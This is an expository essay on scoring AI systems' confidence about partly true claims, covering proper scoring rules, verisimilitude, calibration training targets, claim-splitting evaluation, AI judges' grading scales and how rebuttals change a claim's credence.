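Evaluators should therefore say which version they use and publish the average of v(1 − v) for the test set, so that readers can convert scores between versions. They can also report how much a system improves on always reporting the same value, because this improvement is the same in both versions. Comparing improvements across test sets still requires care, since the perfect system improves on always reporting 0.5 by 0.25 on the clear set but can improve by only 0.15 on the mixed one.

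The mixture method also works for other scoring rules. With the log score, a perfect report on a half-true claim receives a penalty of 0.69, the same as a 50% report on a claim that is entirely true or entirely false. Subtracting the lowest achievable score for each claim removes this penalty without affecting the incentives.

### When one number is not enough

Neither version distinguishes a system that is certain a claim is half true from one that is certain the claim is either true or false and thinks the two equally likely. Both systems report 0.5, so they get the same score whatever value the answer key gives the claim. Keefe notes the same difficulty with Smith's single degree of belief.

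The scorer can solve the problem by asking the system for a separate probability for each level of truth: 0 (false), 1/2 (half true) and 1 (true). A suitable way to grade these probabilities is the ranked probability score, which the meteorologist Edward Epstein proposed in 1969 for forecasts with ordered categories.

With three levels, the method turns the report into one credence that the original claim is at least half true and another that it is fully true. Each of these two claims is either true or false once the level is known. The ranked probability score is the sum of their Brier scores.

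A system that is certain a claim is half true has credence 1 that the claim is at least half true and credence 0 that it is fully true. A system that considers the claim equally likely to be fully true or fully false has credence 0.5 in both. If the claim turns out to be half true, the first system scores 0 and the second scores 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. If it turns out to be fully true, the first scores 1 and the second scores 0.5. The table also includes a system that considers all three levels equally likely.

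| System's view | Score if the truth is 0 | Score if the truth is 1/2 | Score if the truth is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainly half true | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Evenly true or false | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| All three levels equally likely | 0.56 | 0.22 | 0.56 |

All three systems have the same expected degree of truth, 0.5, so a scorer who asked for one number would have treated them alike.

The ranked probability score is strictly proper because each Brier score has its lowest expected value when the system reports its real credence, and the two credences together determine the probabilities of all three levels. If a system gives equal probability to true and false, its expected score is 0.5 when it reports those probabilities and 1 when it reports certainty that the claim is half true.

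Asking for the levels loses no information either, since the average of the two credences is the expected degree of truth. In the drug example, the system is 0.8 sure that "no serious side effects" is at least half true and 0.5 sure that it is fully true, so the expected degree of truth is 0.65.

A scorer could instead add up the squared differences between the three probabilities and the correct values, which are 1 for the correct level and 0 for the other two. This rule is also strictly proper, but it ignores the order of the levels. If a claim is fully true, a system that was certain it was half true and one that was certain it was false would both score 2. The ranked probability score gives the first system 1 and the second 2.

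The philosopher Graham Oddie argues that it matters how close a wrong answer is to the truth. In his example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, people consider whether the flag of Suriname has one, two or three stars, and the right answer is one. Oddie thinks that someone who is certain it has two is closer to the truth than someone who divides their credence evenly between two and three. Adding the squared differences gives these people penalties of 2 and 1.5, which reverses Oddie's order. The ranked probability score gives them penalties of 1 and 1.25, which agrees with him. The encyclopedia adds that measures that agree with Oddie here conflict with closeness to the truth in other ways, so this example alone cannot settle which score is right.

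Scales with more levels work the same way. A fact-checking scale with six verdicts has five steps between them, so the score is the sum of five Brier scores. Dividing by the number of steps keeps long scales from producing larger scores than short ones. The basic formula weights every step equally, but a designer can give the steps different positive weights without losing strict propriety. For a claim about a drug's safety, the step from "false" to "half true" might matter more than the step from "half true" to "true".

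### Soft targets in training

Developers face the same ambiguity when they train a model to state its confidence. The target is usually 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A soft target is a number in between, and its meaning depends on how the developer calculated it.

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, use soft targets because reasoning models start with a narrow range of stated confidences. In three models they examined, fewer than 5 percent of responses had a stated confidence below 0.5. Reinforcement learning can reward only the confidences that a model states, so low values that it rarely states receive little training.

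The problem persisted in Qwen3-8B trained with RLCR, which combines a point for a right answer with the Brier score. Its accuracy was 39.1 percent lower on a hard set of mathematics problems than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7 percent lower.

To fix this, they add a round of supervised training before the reinforcement learning. They sample 50 responses to each question and set each response's confidence target halfway between the question's success rate and the response's own mark (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If 60 percent of the responses are right, the target is 0.8 for a right response and 0.3 for a wrong one. The average target is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.6, the same as the success rate.

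Wang and colleagues use this fact to prove that soft targets preserve the right incentive for each question. They score a confidence against a soft target with the mixture version of any strictly proper rule. Because this version is linear in the target, the expected score depends only on the average target. The best single confidence for a question is therefore still the chance of answering it correctly. The distance version would lead to the same best confidence, since for any given target the two scores differ by an amount that doesn't depend on the confidence.

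The proof covers only the case where a model gives the same confidence to every answer to a question, but a model can also base its confidence on the particular answer it has written. In the example, a model that could detect that its answer was certainly right would match its target by outputting 0.8, although its credence should be 1. The soft targets pull confidence towards the question's success rate, and the later reinforcement learning has to correct this.

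The training data also depart from the proof's assumptions. Because 61 percent of the original targets were exactly 0 or 1, the researchers selected equal numbers of responses for each target value, and they found by experiment that this kept calibration comparable. Across 16 sets of questions and five reinforcement learning methods, the extra training reduced calibration error and made confidence better at separating right answers from wrong ones, while accuracy stayed about the same.

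These targets reflect how often the model answers a question correctly, not how true the answer is. An entirely correct answer can have a target of 0.8 only because the model often gets that question wrong. In another dataset, 0.8 might mean that four out of five judges called a claim true, or that all of them called it mostly true. A model trained on a mixture of such datasets cannot learn what its own "0.8" should mean to a user.

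Developers can distinguish disagreement from half-truth by keeping a separate target for each step on the scale, equal to the share of judges who rate the claim at least that true. If five of ten judges call a claim true and five call it false, the targets are 0.5 for "at least half true" and 0.5 for "fully true". If all ten call it half true, the targets are 1 and 0. Developers can then apply the mixture version of the Brier score to each step and add the results, which gives the average ranked probability score against the judges' verdicts. A model trained on this score could learn to report disagreement and half-truth differently.

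## Partly correct and nearly correct claims

Inaccurate figures and half-right summaries can deserve a value between 0 and 1 even though none of their words is vague. Before a scorer can grade reports about such claims, whoever writes the answer key has to work out a value for each claim.

### Values for quantities and compounds

Romero proposes one formula for inaccurate figures and another for compound claims. For a figure, let μ be the value claimed, e the best estimate from the evidence, and s a "characteristic scale", the size of error at which a claim stops earning any credit. The claim is worth

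1 − |μ − e|/s,

or 0 if the error is larger than s. For quantities with a natural zero, a simple choice of s is the estimate itself. A claimed cut of 50 percent is then worth 1 − 10/40 = 0.75 if the trial found 40 percent, and claimed cuts of 80 and 100 percent are both worth 0.

For a compound claim, the scorer lists the parts, gives each one a value and takes the mean. If some parts matter more than others, the scorer weights each part by its relevance and takes the weighted mean. Romero uses the mean only to measure how much of a sentence's content fits the facts. He keeps classical logic and does not intend the mean as a truth-functional "and". He offers no general rules for "or" and "not".

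Earlier versions of the theory valued "A and B" at the average of A and B and applied that rule repeatedly to longer claims. This made a claim's value depend on how its parts were grouped, even though the grouping doesn't change its meaning. Suppose a summary contains three claims: the drug cuts admissions, patients take it once a day, and it has no serious side effects. If these are worth 1, 1 and 0, averaging the first two gives 1, and averaging that with the third gives 0.5. Averaging the last two first gives 0.5, and averaging that with the first gives 0.75.

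The results differ because the part that enters last gets half the total weight and the other two get a quarter each. Averaging all three parts at once gives 0.67 in any order. Romero credits Gracia Di Rienzo, who used parts worth 1, 0.5 and 0, with discovering the flaw. A program that averages the claim scores in each section of an AI-written report, and then averages the section scores, has the same flaw unless it weights each section by its number of claims.

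Relevance weights keep unrelated truths from raising the overall value. In one of Romero's examples, a laboratory report gives an electrical resistance as 10 ohms when it is 100, so the claim has a value of 0.1. The report also gives nine correct measurements of marks on the specimen holder, which raise the plain mean of all ten values to 0.91. For a question about the resistance, the nine measurements get a weight of 0 and the overall value stays at 0.1. This protection is complete only when the weight of each unrelated claim is exactly 0, because many small weights can add up to a large one.

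### Choosing the scale and the weights

The results depend heavily on the scale. Suppose a trial finds that a drug cuts admissions by 40 percent and causes liver failure in 1 percent of patients. One summary says that the drug halves admissions and causes no serious harm. Another says that it cuts admissions by 20 percent and seriously harms 1 percent of patients. The table shows each summary's value on two scales, with its two parts weighted equally.

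| Summary | Scale equal to the measured figure | Scale of 100 percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Halves admissions, no serious harm | 0.75 and 0, mean 0.375 | 0.90 and 0.99, mean 0.945 |
| Cuts admissions by 20 percent, harms 1 percent | 0.50 and 1, mean 0.75 | 0.80 and 1, mean 0.90 |

The ranking reverses, and neither scale suits the claim about harm. On the 100-point scale, "no serious harm" loses only 0.01 if the drug destroys the liver of one patient in a hundred. On the other scale, it scores 0 whether the real rate is one patient in a hundred or one in a million. A better scale might be based on the rate of harm at which doctors would stop prescribing the drug. Romero requires the scorer to justify the scale by the purpose of the assessment before seeing which claim scores higher on it.

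The score also depends on how the scorer describes the result. A 40 percent cut leaves 60 percent of admissions, while "halves" implies that 50 percent remain. If the scorer compares the admissions that remain and again divides the error by the measured figure, "halves" scores 1 − 10/60 = 0.83 instead of 0.75.

The weights matter less in this example. On the first scale, the first summary wins only if admissions count for more than four times as much as safety. On the second scale, it loses only if safety counts for more than ten times as much as admissions. A scorer can report break-even points like these so that readers who disagree about the weights can see whether it changes the ranking.

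The mean also lets accuracy in one part make up for an error in another. Romero compares a description that is exactly right on one part and wrong by the full scale on the other with a description that is wrong by 0.6 of the scale on both. Their mean scores are 0.5 and 0.4, so the first description scores higher. If the penalty is the square of the error, the means are 0.5 and 0.64, and the second scores higher. The second also scores higher if each description is scored by its worst part, because the scores are then 0 and 0.4.

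Valuing a claim by its worst part makes sense when every part has to be good enough. Similarly, in GRADE, the system for rating medical evidence, raters who need one overall rating take the lowest rating among the outcomes critical to the decision. Romero keeps the mean but wants scorers to check indispensable requirements separately. That seems right for the drug, since no improvement in the admissions figure should compensate for a hidden risk of liver failure.

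Uncertainty in the evidence can matter more than any of these choices. Romero evaluates a claim that the star ζ Puppis loses 4.0 millionths of a solar mass a year, when astronomers' central estimate is 3.5. Using that estimate as the scale, the claim has a value of 0.86. But the astronomers thought their estimate could be wrong by a factor of two. With the scale still at 3.5, the value would be 0.36 if the real rate were half the estimate, and 0.14 if it were double.

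A scale that depends on the measured figure also gives a system a reason to understate effects. Suppose an AI system assigns equal probability to cuts in admissions of 20, 40 and 60 percent. On a fixed 100-point scale, its best single figure is 40. If the scale is instead the cut the trial measures, a claim of 20 scores 1, 0.5 or 0.33 for those three outcomes, an average of 0.61, while a claim of 40 averages only 0.56. Understating the effect gives the best average score because the same error lowers the score more when the measured cut is small.

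### Rewarding credence near the truth

Romero's formula scores what a system claims without accounting for how confident it was. Scoring rules do account for confidence, but many of them don't account for how close a wrong answer is to the truth. Suppose two people each have a credence of 0.9 that the solar system has eight planets, but one puts the remaining 0.1 on seven planets and the other puts it on one planet. Both get the same log score and the same sum of squared errors over the possible numbers of planets, although seven is much closer to the truth.

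Schoenfield (2022), in *Accuracy and Verisimilitude*, describes a danger in rewarding closeness to the truth. If someone's evidence supports a credence of 0.9 that there are eight planets and 0.1 that there is one, and rules out every other number, it would be odd for them to move the 0.1 to seven in order to be nearer the truth. A good score should rank someone who honestly put 0.1 on seven above this person, without tempting this person to pretend to have the same credence.

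The ranked probability score does this by adding up the Brier scores for "there is at most one planet", "there are at most two" and so on. If there are eight planets, the person who put 0.1 on seven gets a penalty of 0.01, and the one who put it on one gets 0.07. But before the truth is known, the second person expects a penalty of 0.63 from an honest report and 0.69 from moving the 0.1 to seven. Moving it would reduce the penalty if there were eight planets, but on average this would be outweighed by the increase if there were one.

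Oddie argues in *What Accuracy Could Not Be* that no proper score can fully respect closeness to the truth. His example is a forecast that answers two questions, whether tomorrow will be hot and whether it will be rainy. It turns out to be both. "Hot and dry" and "cold and rainy" each get one question wrong, and "cold and dry" gets both wrong.

A score that gives equal weight to every proposition about the weather cannot rank these mistakes. If it is actually hot and rainy, being certain of "hot and dry" and being certain of "cold and dry" get the same score, because each gets seven of the fifteen propositions right. "Cold and dry" is wrong about both the temperature and the rain, but it implies other truths, such as "it is hot if and only if it is rainy". Joyce suggested that a belief closer to the truth would score better because it brings more true beliefs with it, but here both beliefs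 bring the same number.

Putting all the weight on "hot" and "rainy" solves that problem, as the first two rows of the table show.

| Forecast | Credence in "hot" | Credence in "rainy" | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain of hot and dry | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Certain of cold and dry | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Evenly split between hot and dry, and cold and rainy | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The third row conflicts with a principle that Oddie calls Proximity. He holds that moving all of one's credence to whichever answer is nearest the truth, among those one had considered possible, should never make one less accurate. The two answers in the third row are equally near the truth, so moving all credence to "hot and dry" should not increase the penalty, but it doubles it.

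Other proper scores have the same effect. Suppose the penalty for one question runs from 0 to 1 and treats errors about truths and falsehoods alike. Someone with credence 0.5 could report 0 and expect a penalty of 0.5, so under a proper rule the expected penalty for honestly reporting 0.5 can be no higher. Oddie shows that it must be lower. The split forecaster therefore averages a penalty below 0.5 over the two questions, while the forecaster who is certain of "hot and dry" averages exactly 0.5. Oddie extends the proof to a wide range of other weights, including weights that depend on which answer is true, although for those he needs a stronger version of Proximity.

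Schoenfield accepts the mathematics but thinks Proximity is too strong, because it assumes that only two things can matter, how much credence the truth gets and how close the rest of the credence is to the truth. A scorer who values closeness can also value hedging between falsehoods. Dunn (2018), in *Accuracy, Verisimilitude, and Scoring Rules*, similarly replies that a forecaster who becomes certain of one false answer has overcommitted to it. This reply is persuasive for anyone who has to act on the forecast, because the split forecaster might pack an umbrella when one certain of a dry day would not.

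Schoenfield proposes a weaker requirement. If two people's credences differ only in that the credences for two answers are swapped, the person with the larger credence in the answer nearer the truth should score better. For quantities, she requires this only when both answers are on the same side of the truth. She proves that a weighted Brier score can meet the requirement if all its weight goes to propositions such as "there are at most four planets", as in the ranked probability score.

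The restriction to one side is necessary. In a simplified version of Schoenfield's example, there are three planets, and two people each put 0.9 on one planet. The first puts the remaining 0.1 on two planets, and the second puts it on five. The first person's credence is nearer the truth, but the second gets the lower ranked probability penalty, 1.64 against 1.81, because the first was certain of the falsehood "there are at most two planets" and the second was only 0.9 sure of it. Absolute error would rank them the other way, but it is improper, and it would give the person in the earlier example an incentive to move 0.1 from one planet to seven.

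Schoenfield proved her results for particular sets of possibilities and left open whether every set has a proper score that values closeness. Before her paper appeared in print, McCutcheon (2020) proved in *A Note on Verisimilitude and Accuracy* that every set does. This result is consistent with Oddie's theorem because it uses a notion of valuing closeness that, like Schoenfield's, is less demanding than Proximity.

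### Who decides what counts as close

A proper score that rewards closeness to the truth needs a list of propositions and their weights. Dunn thinks the interests of the scorer or the forecaster should determine both. In his example, the evening turns out rainy and windy. A forecaster starts with a credence of 0.1 in that outcome and 0.3 in each of the other three, then rules out "no rain and no wind" and scales up the rest. Her credence in rain and her credence in wind each rise from 0.4 to 0.57, so her forecast improves if those propositions matter most. But she also becomes more confident that there will be only rain or only wind, so her forecast gets worse if the main question is whether exactly one will happen.

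Dunn also shows that the log score can improve as someone becomes almost certain of falsehoods, because it depends only on the credence in the complete truth. Suppose three claims A, B and C are all true, and someone's credences in them are 0.2, 0.81 and 0.81. If the person thought B and C were likely only if A was false, learning that A is true can raise the credence in A to 1 and reduce those in B and C to 0.03. The credence that all three are true rises from 0.003 to 0.016, so the log score improves, although the person is now almost certain that B and C are false.

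Douven's *Scoring in Context* proves that every rule is improper if it sets the weights once the truth is known and penalises credence in a false answer more heavily the farther that answer is from the truth. In his example, David's credences that a student will get an A, a B or a C are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4. Under one such rule, David expects a better score from reporting about 0.15, 0.55 and 0.31. If he adopts those credences, he then expects a better score from changing them again, and after 442 rounds he arrives at 0.083, 0.833 and 0.083. Anyone else who keeps adjusting their credences under the same rule ends up with the same ones, whatever they believed at first.

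Douven still sees a use for such rules, because an employer can use an improper rule to compare forecasters after the event without telling them about it. That defence does not apply to training an AI system, because training adjusts the system towards whatever scores better, even if nobody shows it the formula. For forecasts of ordered outcomes, Douven recommends the ranked probability score, which is proper but accounts only for the order of the answers.

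Order alone is sometimes a poor guide to closeness. In Mărginean's example, a house contains 90 human legs, all belonging to able-bodied people. A guess of 94 may be closer to the truth than a guess of 91, because 91 would require someone with an odd number of legs. He therefore wants the scorer to choose the weights based on the truth once it is discovered. He also blocks Oddie's proof by scoring only mutually exclusive answers, so "hot and dry" counts but "hot" does not.

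This solution has two problems. Mărginean wants certainty in "hot and dry" to score better than an even split between "hot and dry" and "cold and rainy", but the two forecasts tie because his proposed weights are zero for the near misses.

His weights also reward dishonesty. Suppose a system's credences are 0.5 in "hot and rainy", 0.3 in "hot and dry" and 0.2 in "cold and rainy", and that the true answer and its opposite have equal weight. The system would expect a better score from reporting 0.35 and 0.15 for the last two. For training, it is safer to choose the propositions and weights before the truth is known.

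### Fact-checkers' labels

Tests of AI systems often use partial verdicts assigned by people instead of calculated with a formula. PolitiFact, an American fact-checking site, uses six labels: "True", "Mostly True", "Half True", "Mostly False", "False" and "Pants on Fire". A claim can be "Half True" because it leaves out important details or takes something out of context, even if every word is accurate. "Pants on Fire" is for false claims that are also ridiculous. The scale therefore combines accuracy, completeness and absurdity, so a system that correctly predicts "Half True" may be detecting an omission rather than an error.

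The labels "true", "half true" and "false" have an order but no set distances between them. Suppose a checker rates ten answers from each of two AI systems. All of the first system's answers are half true, while six of the second's are true and four are false. If a half-truth counts as 0.5, the second system leads by 0.6 to 0.5. If it counts as 0.7, the first system leads by 0.7 to 0.6.

If, for every label, one system has a larger share of answers at or above that label, it has the higher average whatever increasing numbers the scorer assigns. The two systems here don't meet this condition, because the first has more answers that are at least half true and the second has more that are fully true. The scorer should report both shares instead of an average.

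When the system itself predicts the label, the ranked probability score requires only that the labels be ordered, but the weights on the steps between them can still change which system scores better.

GRADE's four levels of certainty are also ordered labels. An AI system that rated the evidence on admissions "high" and the evidence on side effects "very low" should not average the two ratings, because that would hide the difference between them, which is the most useful part of the answer for a doctor.

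### Splitting long answers into claims

Evaluators often score a long answer by splitting it into short factual claims and calculating the share that a reference source supports. This share is Romero's unweighted mean when every part is scored 0 or 1. He notes that the philosophers Cevolani and Schurz had already used the share of true parts as a measure of approximate truth.

The score depends on how finely the evaluator splits the answer. Suppose the drug halves admissions but causes liver failure. The answer "The drug halves admissions and has no serious side effects" then has one true part out of two, for a score of 0.5. If the evaluator splits the second part into "no liver failure", "no strokes", "no heart damage" and "no seizures", and only the first of these is false, the same answer scores 0.8.

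Strict logical equivalence does not prevent this. In another of Romero's examples, someone claims that a resistance is exactly 240 ohms when the measurement is 200, which is worth 0.8 on a scale of 200. The claim is equivalent to "at least 240 ohms and at most 240 ohms". The first half is worth 0.8 and the second is worth 1, so splitting the claim raises its value to 0.9. To keep the value unchanged, the parts must have the same total weight as the original claim and the same total of weight times value. Dividing the original weight equally between the two halves meets only the first condition here.

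Splitting can also lose content. "Admissions fell because patients took the drug" might become "admissions fell" and "patients took the drug". Both could be true even if the fall had another cause, so an answer whose main point was wrong could get a perfect score. The evaluator needs to keep the causal claim as a separate part.

Scoring an answer by the share of its claims that are supported also rewards saying little. An answer that says only that the drug comes as a tablet could score 1. When Romero compares rival descriptions, he has both cover the same quantities, so neither gains by leaving something out. An evaluator can similarly list in advance the points any good answer should cover, and separately record any point the evidence cannot settle.

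### Human raters and AI judges

Many benchmarks average the scores of several raters. Those averages are more trustworthy when the raters agree, but correlation is a poor measure of agreement. If one rater always gives a point more than another, their scores correlate perfectly although they never agree. The intraclass correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect agreement, can measure agreement on the actual scores, either for a single rater or for the average of a panel.

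The reliability of a single rater can be very different from that of a panel's average. If a single rater's reliability is 0.4, the average of twelve such raters has a reliability of 12 × 0.4/(1 + 11 × 0.4) = 0.89. A benchmark can therefore have a dependable average score for each item even if its raters often disagree. The 0.89 applies only to the panel's average and would not justify trusting one fact-checker's verdict.

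Developers increasingly use language models instead of human raters to judge answers. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the range of the grading scale affects the models' judgments. Six models rated 5,497 items from six benchmarks on scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. All three scales allowed fractions, so a model could give an answer exactly 60 percent of the maximum score on any of them.

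The AI judges were fairly consistent across scales on tasks with clearer criteria, such as rating how similar two sentences are. They were much less consistent when rating the quality of open-ended conversations and summaries. On such tasks, a score of 3 out of 5 is not interchangeable with 6 out of 10, and studies that use different scales may not be comparable.

Li and colleagues also had twelve graduate students rate 150 of the items on all three scales. Average human and model scores agreed best on the 0–5 scale and worst on the 0–10 scale. The human and model panels were both highly reliable on every scale, so models that agreed with each other did not necessarily agree with people.

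The advantage of the 0-to-5 scale may not hold everywhere. The best scale differed between benchmarks, and the human comparison used only 25 items from each. The judges included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which newer models have since surpassed. A developer who wants an AI judge to give partial credit should have people rate a sample of the same answers and choose the scale on which the judge's ratings come closest to theirs.

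## How a partial rebuttal changes a claim's standing

A claim's standing can change whenever somebody objects to it in a discussion, whereas an answer key gives the claim one fixed value. Many objections are partial rebuttals, which weaken a claim without refuting all of it. A partial rebuttal can lower the credence a listener should have in the claim, refute one of its components, or show that it is only approximately right.

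Suppose an AI system has said that a drug halves hospital admissions and has no serious side effects. If a critic mentions a second trial that found no fall in admissions, the claim could still be true, but the system should be less confident of it. If the critic proves that the drug caused liver failure in some patients, the claim as a whole is false, but the part about admissions may be as well supported as before. If the critic proves that the drug cuts admissions by 40 percent, the system's credence that it cuts them by exactly half should drop to 0, although that figure is still close to the truth, and its credence that the drug reduces admissions at all should rise to nearly 1.

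Refuting one component leaves the credence in another unchanged only if the two are independent. Suppose the system has credence 0.7 that the drug reduces admissions, 0.6 that it has no serious side effects, and 0.35 that both are true. (The last figure would be 0.42 if the two were independent, but potent drugs may be more likely to do both good and harm.) The system then has credence 0.4 that the drug has serious side effects, and 0.7 − 0.35 = 0.35 that it has them and also reduces admissions. If a critic proves that there are serious side effects, the credence that both original components are true should fall to 0, but the credence in reduced admissions should rise to 0.35/0.4 = 0.875.

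### Rebutting and undercutting

The philosopher John Pollock distinguished rebutting objections, which give a reason to think a claim false, from undercutting ones, which only weaken the evidence for it. In his best-known example, an object looks red, and somebody points out that a red light is shining on it. The object's appearance is then no longer good evidence of its colour, but the light is no reason to think the object isn't red, since red things also look red under a red light.

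In probability theory, the effect of a rebutting objection depends on its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the objection's evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. The new odds on the claim are the old odds multiplied by this ratio. A credence of 0.8 means odds of 4 to 1. An objection with a likelihood ratio of 1/2 reduces them to 2 to 1, which is a credence of 0.67. The same objection lowers a credence of 0.5 to 0.33, but lowers one of 0.99 only to 0.98. Three independent objections of this strength would lower a credence of 0.8 to 0.33.

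An undercutting objection changes the likelihood ratio of evidence that a system has already used. Suppose the system starts with credence 0.5 that a drug works, then reads a favourable report that had probability 0.8 if the drug works and 0.2 if it does not. Its credence rises to 0.8. A critic then shows an even chance that the source reports at random, giving a favourable report half the time whether or not the drug works. The report's probability is now 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.65 if the drug works and 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.35 if it does not, so the credence falls to 0.65.

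If the chance of random reporting is r, the credence is 0.8 − 0.3r, so undercutting alone never takes it below 0.5, even if the source is certainly reporting at random. In general, the lower limit is the listener's credence without the report. To lower it further, the critic needs evidence against the drug itself.

The credence also depends on the kind of fault suspected. If the source is suspected of always reporting favourably, the probability of the report becomes 0.9 if the claim is true and 0.6 if it is false, and the credence falls to 0.6 instead of 0.65. A biased source would produce a favourable report, so receiving one makes bias more likely.

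An undercutting objection can also concern how two pieces of evidence are related. Two independent favourable reports would raise the credence from 0.5 to 0.94. If a critic shows that the second report copied the first, the credence should return to 0.8, its value after one report, even though both reports may be accurate.

### When the objection is itself uncertain

The calculations so far assume that the listener is certain what the evidence is. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a rule for cases in which experience only makes the evidence more or less likely. If the listener's credence in the evidence E becomes q, the new credence in the claim is

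q × P(claim given E) + (1 − q) × P(claim given not-E).

Suppose a blurred scan leaves the system 0.75 sure that a report was favourable. If its credence in the drug would be 0.8 after a favourable report and 0.2 after an unfavourable one, its new credence is 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.65.

The result of Jeffrey's rule depends on the order of the evidence if each experience sets a new value for q. If one glance at the scan sets q to 0.75 and the next sets it to 0.6, q ends at 0.6, but in the reverse order it ends at 0.75. Describing each glance by its likelihood ratio avoids this problem, because multiplication gives the same result in any order.

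The rule also assumes that the two conditional credences, 0.8 and 0.2 here, stay fixed. An objection to the source's reliability changes these numbers, so the rule cannot describe it. The philosopher Jonathan Weisberg has pointed out a related difficulty. Suppose the system treats the report's content as independent of the scanner's condition, and the scan then makes it 0.75 sure that the report was favourable. Jeffrey's rule preserves this independence, so if the system later learns that the scanner fills in blurred words at random, its credence in a favourable report stays at 0.75 when it should fall. One remedy is to treat the scan's appearance as the evidence and include the scanner's reliability in the calculation from the start.

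Pollock denied that degrees of justification follow the laws of probability. He held that an argument is as strong as its weakest link, so ten premises justified to degree 0.9 can justify a conclusion to degree 0.9. If the premises are independent and 0.9 is the credence in each, the credence that all ten are true is only 0.35. He also denied that separate arguments for the same conclusion add up. He treated the agreement of two witnesses as a further piece of evidence with its own strength, which could be low if the witnesses had colluded. He originally thought an objection too weak to defeat an argument had no effect on it, but in 2001 he accepted that it could reduce the conclusion's justification.

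Pollock's theory may describe how people judge arguments, but his degrees of justification cannot replace credences in a test. A system that stated 0.9 for conclusions that were true 35 percent of the time would be badly calibrated. If a degree of justification is not a credence, a proper scoring rule has no outcome to compare it with.

### Lowering one part of a compound claim

Many-valued logic has rules for calculating how a change in one part of a compound claim affects the whole. Suppose that in "the drug is fast-acting and well tolerated", "fast-acting" has a degree of truth of 0.6 and "well tolerated" has 0.9, and an objection shows that the second value should be lower. The table gives results for the minimum, product and Łukasiewicz rules for "and", as well as the mean of the two parts.

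| Degrees of the two parts | Minimum | Product | Łukasiewicz | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.9, before the objection | 0.6 | 0.54 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 0.6 and 0.7, after a mild objection | 0.6 | 0.42 | 0.3 | 0.65 |
| 0.6 and 0.2, after a serious objection | 0.2 | 0.12 | 0 | 0.40 |

Under the minimum rule, the mild objection has no effect on the compound because the other part is still less true. Under the Łukasiewicz rule, the serious objection makes the compound completely false, so further objections to either part change nothing.

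None of these rules determines how far an objection should lower the value assigned to the part. New evidence changes the listener's estimate of a claim's degree of truth, not the degree itself, and weighing that evidence requires probabilities.

In the earlier example, the worst event in a trial could be a mild rash, a brief fainting spell or liver failure, and the claim "no serious side effects" had an expected degree of truth of 0.65. Suppose a critic finds that the trial ended early, which is twice as likely after a fainting spell or liver failure as after a rash. The claim's degrees of truth for the three events stay at 1, 0.5 and 0, but the events' probabilities change from 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to 0.33, 0.40 and 0.27. The expected degree of truth therefore falls to 0.53.

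### Recording support and refutation separately

Several frameworks record the evidence for a claim separately from the evidence against it, so they can distinguish a credence of 0.5 based on no evidence from one based on strong evidence on both sides.

In the 1970s, the logician Nuel Belnap designed a simple four-valued logic for a computer that receives information from several sources. Each claim is marked "true", "false", "both" or "neither", depending on what the sources have said about it. A rebuttal from a new source changes "true" to "both". Withdrawing the only source changes "true" to "neither". The values record what the sources have reported, so "both" doesn't mean that the claim is really true and false.

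Belnap's "and" counts a compound as reported true if its sources support both parts, and as reported false if they deny either part. Suppose sources conflict about whether a drug works and none has mentioned its side effects. "It works and it is safe" then has the value "false", because at least one source has denied that the drug works and none has said that it is safe.

Some fact-checking datasets make the same distinctions. *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation* (Freedman, Dejl and colleagues, 2026) describes the labels of two of them. AVeriTeC has separate labels for claims that are supported, claims that are refuted, claims with too little evidence, and claims with conflicting or cherry-picked evidence. FEVER has only "not enough info" for unsettled claims. Neither Belnap's values nor these labels have degrees, so one doubtful blog post can move a claim from "true"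 to "both" as easily as ten trials can.

Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer's theory of belief functions adds degrees of support by dividing one unit of belief into a part for a claim, a part against it and an uncommitted part. If a favourable report has a 0.8 chance of coming from a reliable source, and an unreliable source's reports are no evidence either way, 0.8 of the belief supports the claim and 0.2 is uncommitted.

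Suppose another source, with a 0.5 chance of being reliable, then denies the claim. Dempster's rule multiplies the probabilities for each combination of reliable and unreliable sources. This gives a 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 chance that only the favourable source is reliable, a 0.1 chance that only the critical one is, and a 0.1 chance that neither is. The remaining 0.4 is for both being reliable, which is impossible because they contradict each other, so the rule discards it and divides the other amounts by 0.6. The table compares the result with that of an undercutting objection that halves the first source's chance of being reliable. The last column splits the uncommitted amount equally to give a single number.

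| Evidence | For | Against | Uncommitted | Single number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable report alone | 0.80 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| With the rebutting report | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.75 |
| With the undercutting objection instead | 0.40 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.70 |

Rebutting creates belief against the claim, while undercutting only increases the uncommitted amount. The single numbers match the credences that probability theory gives someone who starts at 0.5 and assumes that unreliable sources report at random. In this case, belief functions therefore add information about why the credence changed, without changing the credence.

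Discarding contradictions can produce strange results when sources disagree strongly. In Lotfi Zadeh's example, one doctor gives 0.99 to meningitis and 0.01 to a brain tumour, and another gives 0.99 to concussion and 0.01 to a tumour. The tumour is the only diagnosis they share, so Dempster's rule makes it certain, although both doctors thought it very unlikely. A system that uses the rule should also report how much belief it discarded, which here is 0.9999.

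Audun Jøsang's subjective logic similarly divides an opinion into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, but it can calculate them from counts of evidence. With r observations for a claim and s against it, belief is r/(r + s + 2), disbelief is s/(r + s + 2) and uncertainty is 2/(r + s + 2). The claim's probability is its belief plus the product of its uncertainty and base rate.

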